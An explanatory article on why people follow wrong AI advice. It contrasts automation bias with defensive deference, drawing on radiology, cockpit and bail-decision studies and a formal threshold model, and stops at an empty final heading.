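# Defensive deference and automation bias: two explanations of overreliance on AI

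## What is overreliance on AI, and what are the two explanations of it?

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong and the person could have done better without it. The advice may be a mark on a medical scan, a risk score for a defendant or an answer from a chatbot, and the recipient usually has the authority to reject it. There are two main explanations of why people often fail to reject wrong advice. The cognitive explanation is that they trust the system too much, or stop checking it, and so repeat its mistakes. The strategic explanation is that they doubt the advice but follow it anyway, because rejecting it would expose them to blame if things went wrong.

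Automation bias and defensive deference can both explain the same event. Suppose a radiologist opens a brain scan on which software has marked a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The mark is a false alarm, but the radiologist orders a follow-up scan. The patient's record would be the same under either explanation. With automation bias, the radiologist may have glanced at the image, seen the mark and taken it for an aneurysm. With defensive deference, the radiologist may have studied the artery, concluded that it was almost certainly healthy, and ordered the scan anyway because a missed aneurysm with a software warning on file would look terrible in court.

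*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Munich that found signs of both automation bias and defensive deference. Nine radiologists read twenty brain scans twice, once with AI software and once without. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm. When they could see the marks, they gave that rating to only 7 of 30, so their opinions had changed, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear in both conditions. Yet two radiologists commented that in real practice they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.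 The study is a poor test of whether they would, because nobody could sue them over their readings.

Hospital records don't help much in sorting such cases. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, and some radiologists who disagree with a false alarm now write down why. Agreeing with the AI requires no such note, so the records are more likely to include a reason for overriding it than for following it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram rating after seeing an AI's output. These were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A resident who looks again and sees a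 real lesion is using the tool well, but the changed rating looks the same as one changed out of trust in the AI.

### Four combinations of advice and response

Advice can be correct or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it, which means deciding against it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
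| **Wrong advice** | Overreliance | Appropriate override |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms this way and warn against judging reliance by how often people agree with the AI. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will look very successful even if they can't tell good advice from bad. The condition that the person could have done better alone also matters. If they would have made the same mistake unaided, the wrong advice made no difference, so experimenters need to measure what people decide without the AI.

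In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. But Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overreliance as "typically unintentional" and as the product of misaligned trust or expectations. Defensive deference is deliberate, as when a radiologist orders a pointless scan for legal protection, so this wording treats it as atypical before anyone has collected evidence. A definition that covered only the behaviour would leave the cause open.

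### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, and so repeating the machine's errors. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake (Skitka, in *Automation*). A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, such as treating a healthy artery as diseased because the software marked it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking an aneurysm that the software left unmarked.

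One of Skitka's experiments put 80 students through simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always accurate. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

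Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system too little, usually because the system has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a shared explanation based on attention.

People can show automation bias even after looking at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they attend to contrary evidence but still give the machine more weight. In both forms, people have no remaining objection to the machine when they act. A pilot who never checks the gauges has no opinion of their own to set against the computer's, and a pilot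 who reads them but decides that the computer must know better has given up their own opinion.

### Defensive deference

The strategic explanation starts from research on organisations. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive when the decision-maker chooses an option they think is second-best for the organisation or client in order to protect themselves. Their opening example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires a consulting firm so that the consultants can take the blame if the plan fails. In their survey of 950 managers in a German public administration, managers said that on average 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, and 80% admitted to at least one. The survey relied on self-reports and did not cover AI, but its results suggest that the motive is common.

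In defensive deference, a person follows AI advice they privately doubt because following it is safer for them if things go wrong. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, described the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Self-protection can lead people to take risks, though it often looks like caution. Artinger and colleagues point to investors who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. Similarly, a judge who privately thinks a defendant is dangerous might grant release because the risk score was low and the judge could partly blame the score if the release went badly.

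The two explanations differ in what happens to the person's private judgement, meaning what they believe is right after seeing the advice, whether or not they act on it. In automation bias, the person has come to believe the machine's answer or never formed a judgement. In defensive deference, the person keeps their own judgement but does not act on it. If the radiologist were sure that nobody would ever trace the decision back to them, one who believed the mark would still order the follow-up, while one who had ordered it only for protection would cancel it.

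The two explanations call for different remedies. Training people to catch the software's errors can help a radiologist who missed an error, but it does little for one who saw the error and went along with it for fear of a lawsuit. Changing who bears the blame could help the second radiologist overrule the software, but it would not make the first more attentive.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. They argue that this kind of deference comes from institutional incentives and is not automation bias.

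People can distrust an AI tool and still fear the consequences of overriding it. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 2 of them trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, while 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. The conditions for defensive deference were present for some of them, but the survey did not measure how many gave in to the software.

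Defensive deference has no settled name. Management and medical researchers write about defensive decision making, and others call the same idea reputational cover or reduced liability. Economists have a more formal version. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge or doctor for whom a mistake is personally worse if it went against the recommendation. Advice then changes what the decision-maker wants as well as what they believe, and it shifts how likely a bad outcome must be before they choose the cautious option. Their concept is somewhat wider than defensive deference. Such a mistake may be worse because of audits or public backlash, but it may also be worse because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which can affect someone who has nobody to fear.

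Other authors include the strategic motive in automation bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, and then calls the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice "automation bias". That definition combines believing and following, which need to be separated here. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Nearly any habit of overreliance would fit that definition, whatever the reason for it. So when a paper reports automation bias, it may have shown only that people followed wrong advice.

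### When following wrong advice is sensible

Every study of overreliance has to rule out a third possibility, that the person was right to follow the advice. Suppose a doctor working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases and an AI does so in 90, with their errors independent of each other. They will disagree in about 26 cases, of which the AI will be right in 18 and the doctor in 8. If the doctor cannot tell which of them is right when they disagree, following the AI every time is the best policy available, and it raises the number of correct answers from 80 to 90. In eight cases, the doctor will still give up a right answer for a wrong one, and someone who examined only those cases would conclude that the doctor relied too much on the AI.

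Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of them, the expert abandoned an independent assessment for the AI's. The switch improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. Switching did some harm on balance, but it looks much worse if the 38 errors are considered without the 29 improvements.

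A fairer test is whether the person had evidence in that case that should have stopped them from deferring. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. As a counterexample, they describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't very sure. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few people who have irregular incomes, but accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally done well. The officer's low confidence does not justify accepting the label, because the officer had a specific reason to discount it.

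Relying on the software can also be sensible in the aneurysm case. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm, and software that catches 91.2% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 16.5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people scanned, the software would flag about 180, of whom about 18, or one in ten, would have an aneurysm (the paper gives one in nine). A radiologist who thinks a flag is probably false is therefore right about most flags, but may still order the follow-up for the patient's sake, because a missed aneurysm can kill. The radiologist can doubt a prediction, which estimates how likely an outcome is, and still agree with a recommendation about what to do. Ordering the follow-up despite doubting the flag is defensive deference only if the radiologist thinks the follow-up is the wrong choice for the patient. The least experienced readers in Munich had good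 reason to rely on the software in any case, because the share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100% with it.

People can also over-rely on AI to save effort, whether or not they have formed their own judgement. Kim and colleagues found that average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the software, which is a benefit if the radiologists skipped only unnecessary work. A radiologist who skips the check to get home on time never forms a private judgement, so the result is automation bias even if skipping was a deliberate choice. Another may be quite sure that a flag is false but let it stand because writing up the disagreement takes too long. This radiologist keeps a private judgement, as in defensive deference, but does not act out of fear of blame.

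## How does automation bias make people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias usually starts with a machine that works well. Someone who checks its first fifty answers and finds nothing wrong learns, correctly, that checking is rarely useful. If they have other work to do, they give that work more attention and the machine less. After a while they stop looking up the evidence and rely on the machine's answer instead. This saves time as long as the machine is right. When it is wrong, they repeat its mistake. Because they didn't check, they may never find out, so their trust doesn't fall.

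Some people trust a machine before they have seen how well it performs. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human assistant. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

People are also more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is harder to verify, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. So the bias can occur without competing tasks, perhaps because a difficult check can take up all of a person's attention.

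### The cockpit experiments

The early evidence came from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA, and two colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist gave the instruction to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots using this checklist did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and others described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

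In a report for NASA, Skitka tested this account in several ways. In the experiment described earlier, when the automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid missed the event far more often than students who did not. All the students also had to keep a moving circle on target with a joystick throughout each flight. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the aided students should have tracked the circle better than the unaided students, but they did not. They also reported putting in as much effort as the others. So the experiment showed that students monitored worse with the aid, but not where their attention went.

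On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Still, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text states the reverse, but the table clearly shows a negative correlation. Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid let the student "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This responsibility was the work of monitoring, and the students had little reason to fear blame. However, they gave these answers after the flights, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers.

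A further experiment tested three possible remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid did not help either.

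Training had a partial effect. Students who received the ordinary instructions followed the aid's wrong advice 3.84 times on average. Those told that they must verify all of its advice did so 3.31 times, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed wrong advice 2.59 times. None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because wrong advice gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid has not announced.

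Skitka then asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look at the other evidence, or look at it but give it too little weight. Three questionnaire studies, with 200 students in total, presented the evidence directly so that the students did not have to look for it. In one scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students were told how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied in reliability and risk. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

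Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check. The questionnaire averages are reasonable evidence against a general preference for computers, but students differed widely, with some consistently leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The questionnaires also stated how reliable each source was. In real work people have to estimate this, and they may overestimate the machine's reliability.

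In the car and reactor scenarios, people also tended to follow whichever source recommended action. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges looked normal, the average choice leaned towards the computer (0.36). When the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed and the computer reported no problem, it leaned towards the gauges by about as much (−0.38). Machine warnings usually call for action, so some of what looks like trust in a warning may be a preference for acting over waiting.

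### Attention as the link between complacency and bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency and automation bias through attention. It found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals. The review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the NASA results, since even the best-trained students followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

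People can look in the right place and still miss what is there. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* distinguishes radiologists who never examine the diseased area from those who examine it but fail to recognise the disease. In a well-known experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a gorilla that experimenters had inserted into one scan. The gorilla was 48 times larger than the average nodule, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The radiologists had no AI, but they were concentrating on finding nodules, and a machine's marks can also cause people to concentrate on one thing and miss another.

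Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The software missed 14 cancers, and the readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Their gaze also settled on new points slightly less often with the software, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain the missed cancers alone, and an average cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour. The readers may have looked at some tumours and taken the lack of a mark from the software as a sign that nothing was wrong.

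False alarms had the opposite effect. Of the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that the software marked in three places. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when working alone, but only two did with the software. The marks came with suspicion scores of 10 to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. The same readers could therefore trust the software too much when it marked nothing, yet be willing to dismiss the marks it did make. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a screening reader normally sees, so the size of either effect in ordinary work is uncertain.

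AI that redirects attention is often useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected cancer more accurately, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. But this makes them more likely to miss a tumour in the areas they now search less. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that people tend to over-rely more on AI marks that appear from the start than on marks that appear after they have made an initial decision.

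### Weak and strong automation bias

In the weak form of automation bias described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people fail to check the advice they are given. They illustrate it with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no advice. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, an error counts as bias only if the person had realistic access to the contrary evidence, so the errors of someone with an impossible workload do not count.

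In strong automation bias, people know the contrary evidence and still believe the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in some of Skitka's earlier work, participants who thought computers were better decision-makers were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted the data in front of them. When the data took effort to find, vigilance mattered more than such beliefs. The two forms may therefore arise in different conditions. People tend to miss evidence that is hard to get, while their opinion of the machine matters more when the evidence is already on the screen.

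In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues described earlier, pathologists did not abandon their own estimates of tumour cells for an AI's more often under time pressure, but their accuracy fell further when they followed bad advice in a hurry. If strong automation bias were only a shortage of attention, time pressure should have made it more frequent. However, there were so few harmful switches that a modest increase would have been hard to detect.

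The clearest example Jovchevski and colleagues offer is a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying the stranger's record of past choices. Among players who judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The players had little reason to worry about blame, so defensive deference is an unlikely explanation. But the experimenters had asked for players' opinions before giving the advice, and a player could have followed the AI out of curiosity without being convinced.

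This gap in the evidence makes strong automation bias easy to mistake for defensive deference. In both cases, the person has seen the contrary evidence, may be able to describe it in detail, and acts against it. Asking whether they checked therefore won't distinguish the two. The difference is in what they believed when they acted, which is hard to establish afterwards.

During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as automation bias because the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some displays were wrong. The operators might still have believed the classification, or they might have doubted it and fired because holding fire against a real missile could have killed them or ended their careers.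 The fact that they noticed the faulty displays rules out inattention to those displays, but it doesn't show whether they believed the classification.

### Wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions that they believe come from an AI. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them control when the errors came. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting how suspicious a breast image is. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had a chance to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

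| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower for the inexperienced group and 37 points lower for the very experienced group. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily led to rate an image as more suspicious than it was, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. Knowledge probably protects people by giving them a firm opinion to weigh against the machine's suggestion,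 but it did not completely protect even the very experienced radiologists.

Overreliance may not explain all of these drops. The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, a limitation reported by Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is much worse than those in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

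The lack of consequences helps separate the two explanations, though. The radiologists had no malpractice suit to fear, so fear of blame is unlikely to have caused errors this large. Some may have followed the supposed AI because they thought the experimenters expected it, but for most of them, the simplest explanation is that the suggestion changed their opinion or that they accepted it without forming their own.

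### Advice from language models

A chatbot can give a doctor a complete diagnosis with reasons, whereas older software would mark a spot on an image. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with optional suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers put serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, although all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by bad suggestions from the benefit of good ones.

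Doctors can also rely too little on the same kind of tool. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with conventional resources, and some could also use GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done better on average by adopting its answers. Some may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

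Sánchez suggests that the main difficulty is checking the advice. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who cannot tell good answers from bad may therefore accept a wrong one and reject a right one. This idea fits the account of automation bias as a substitute for effort, but no study in the review tested it directly. None tested the common worry that fluent, confident prose makes language models especially persuasive, either.

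### How general is the bias?

People also accept wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a similar result in experiments on decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

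This conclusion depends on what automation bias means. If it means giving a machine more weight than a person who offers the same advice, the experiments are evidence against it, and Klingbeil's trust game is evidence for it. If it means letting a machine's output replace one's own weighing of the evidence, comparing an algorithm with a human expert does not show whether it occurred, because participants could have deferred too much to both. The cockpit experiments compared students who had an aid with students who did not, so their results hold even if a human assistant would have misled the students just as badly.

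Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype one already holds. In their second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

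*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Good intuitions could help officers catch a faulty system's errors, but prejudiced intuitions could also lead them to ignore a fair system's corrections.

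## Why would someone follow advice they believe is wrong?

People sometimes follow advice they doubt because the consequences of a mistake would be worse for them if they had ignored the advice than if they had followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess formalize this in a model, which lets one work out how severe the personal consequences must be to change a decision, and why defensive deference and automation bias can lead to identical decisions.

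### The threshold model

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one without knowing whether the outcome will be bad. A judge deciding on bail, for example, can detain a defendant until trial (the safe action) or release them (the risky one). Release is a mistake if the defendant goes on to commit a crime or skip court, and detention is a mistake if they would have done neither.

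An unnecessary detention carries a loss of c_I, and a bad release carries a loss of c_II. If the judge puts the probability of a bad outcome at p, detention has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_I and release has an expected loss of p × c_II. Detention has the lower expected loss when p is above c_I / (c_I + c_II), which is the judge's decision threshold.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty for mistakes that go against a recommendation. If the advice was to detain and the judge releases someone and it turns out badly, the judge bears an extra penalty of Δ_II. If the advice was to release and the judge detains someone unnecessarily, the extra penalty is Δ_I. Mistakes that follow the advice and successful overrides carry no extra penalty. The judge's threshold now depends on the advice.

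| Advice | Decision threshold | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| None | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 0.20 |
| "Detain" | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 0.11 |
| "Release" | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 0.33 |

### A bail example

Suppose an unnecessary detention counts as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.20. The judge also already knows everything that went into the recommendation, so the advice adds no information about the defendant.

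One judge puts the risk at 0.15. Without advice, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 for release and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for detention, so the judge releases the defendant. After a recommendation to detain, a bad release would add 4 to the judge's own loss. The expected loss from release rises to 0.15 × 8 = 1.20, while detention stays at 0.85. The risk threshold for detention has fallen to 1/9, or about 0.11, so the judge detains the defendant. The judge still puts the risk at 0.15 and thinks release would be better for everyone else.

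Another judge puts the risk at 0.30 and would detain the defendant without advice. The recommendation is to release, and if the judge detains the defendant anyway and the detention proves unnecessary, the judge faces an extra penalty of 1. This raises the threshold for detention to 2/6, or 0.33, so the judge releases a defendant they would rather have detained.

These penalties only change borderline decisions. A judge who puts the risk at 0.05 releases the defendant whatever the advice, and one who puts it at 0.50 always detains. Larger penalties affect more cases. With Δ_II at 95, the threshold for releasing someone against advice falls to 0.01, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalties grow without limit, people almost never override the recommendation wrongly. They override it only when they are practically certain, so they ignore much of what they know, and their decisions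 can become worse than with no advice.

People who know less about a case are more often unsure, so the model predicts they will defer more. Greater deference among novices, which Dratsch and colleagues found in mammography, therefore fits both defensive deference and automation bias.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden that comes with every override, whether or not it turns out well. Suppose the paperwork for overriding a recommendation to detain is a burden of 0.5 to the judge. The threshold falls to (1 − 0.5)/5, or 0.10. If the burden is greater than 1, the judge will detain even a defendant they know to be harmless. That cannot happen in the main version of the model, because someone who is certain of being right has no mistake to fear. This second version better fits the radiologist who lets a false flag stand because writing up a disagreement takes too long.

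### Penalties for overriding and cover for following

The extra loss in the example is a penalty for overriding. People may also follow advice because it gives them cover: a mistake hurts them less if the advice recommended it. Suppose the judge who put the risk at 0.30 faces no penalty for overriding. If the judge follows the recommendation to release and the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, which reduces the loss from 4 to 2. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2), which is again 0.33.

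The two thresholds match because they depend only on the ratio of the two costs. Doubling the cost of an unnecessary detention has the same effect as halving the cost of a bad release. Cover can also have the same effect as the penalty in the first judge's case. If a recommendation to detain halves the cost of an unnecessary detention, the threshold falls to 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. Someone who saw only the judges' beliefs and decisions could not tell whether they feared a penalty or welcomed the cover.

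Judges would notice the difference between the penalty and cover. Without advice, the judge at 0.30 detains the defendant, with an expected loss of 0.70. With the penalty, the judge's best choice is to release, with an expected loss of 1.20, so the judge would prefer never to have received the recommendation. With cover, releasing has an expected loss of only 0.60, so the judge is glad to have the recommendation. The Canadian judges and lawyers who liked risk-assessment tools without finding them especially reliable apparently valued them as cover, as does a manager who hires consultants to endorse a decision already made.

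In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses a model of bail decisions to explain why Kentucky judges became more lenient after the state began recommending leniency. Cover is central to the model. The only harm to judges in this part of the model is to their reputations, which a bad release damages less if it followed the recommendation. Albright also gives anecdotes about both cover and the penalty for going against a tool. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which is an attempt at cover, though a legal requirement is stronger than advice. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. That is a penalty for going against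 the tool, though a killing by someone out on low bail would probably have caused an outcry anyway.

When the recommendation is to release a defendant, protection from blame seems the more likely reason to follow it. An unnecessary detention is rarely punished because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done outside jail, while a bad release is much easier to see. McLaughlin and Spiess expect penalties to be similarly lopsided in medicine, where a doctor who orders an unneeded test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A missed disease is much easier to see than an unneeded test.

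Cover can also improve decisions. Suppose the public would put the cost of a bad release at 2, but judges treat it as 4 because such cases end up in the news. Judges then detain anyone with a risk above 0.20, although the public's costs imply a threshold of 0.33. Cover for following a recommendation to release removes this excess caution. If a defendant's risk is 0.30, a self-protective judge would detain them without the recommendation but release them with it, as the public would want. McLaughlin and Spiess make the general point that when people's costs already differ from the institution's, a pull towards the recommendation may improve their decisions.

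### Automation bias in the same terms

Automation bias changes the judge's belief about the risk but not the threshold for detention. If the judge who put the risk at 0.15 has nothing to fear from overriding a recommendation to detain, the threshold stays at 0.20. But the judge reasons that the system must have detected something, and raises the estimate to 0.25. Detention now has an expected loss of 0.75 and release 1.00, so the judge detains the defendant, as the defensive judge did.

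A change in belief is not always a bias. Moving from 0.15 to 0.25 would be correct if the system recommended detention about 1.9 times as often for defendants who would turn out badly as for those who would not, and if its errors were independent of the judge's. In the example, the judge already had all the information behind the recommendation, so the judge's estimate should not have changed.

Both mechanisms can also contribute to the same decision. Suppose the recommendation raises the judge's estimate from 0.15 to 0.18, and a modest penalty of 1 for a bad override lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.17. With either change alone, the judge would still release the defendant, but with both, the judge detains. Since removing either cause would reverse the decision, it makes no sense to ask what share of it was due to automation bias.

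### Where the extra cost comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons why a mistaken override may be worse for the decision-maker than a mistake made by following the recommendation. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can trigger an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor who departed from a recommendation may have more trouble showing that they followed accepted practice. Reviewers assess judges on the reasoning in their written opinions, but a reviewer who knows that a release ended badly may find the reasoning weaker than it was. A hiring manager can more easily explain a disappointing employee if the employee's test results were all favourable.

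The second source is loss aversion. People compare what happened with what would have happened if they had followed the advice, so a mistaken override feels like a loss and a successful one like a gain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this leads to the same choices as the penalties do, so a judge who dreads knowing that the computer was right can behave just like one who dreads bad press. If losses count twice as much as gains, the extra penalties in the bail example are exactly Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 4, so the thresholds are again 0.33 and 0.11.

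Loss aversion blurs the line between the strategic explanation and a psychological one. The loss-averse judge keeps their own estimate of the risk, so this is not automation bias. But promising them anonymity or legal immunity would not change their behaviour. An experimenter who saw people defer in private might conclude that they believed the advice, when some were only avoiding regret.

The two sources may produce different patterns of behaviour. Loss aversion makes both kinds of mistake feel proportionally worse, so it should pull people towards lenient advice as well as cautious advice. Institutional penalties mostly follow visible harm, so they should pull people mainly towards caution. McLaughlin and Spiess did not measure either source, but they show what would follow if people did face these extra losses.

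### When overriding makes people look skilled

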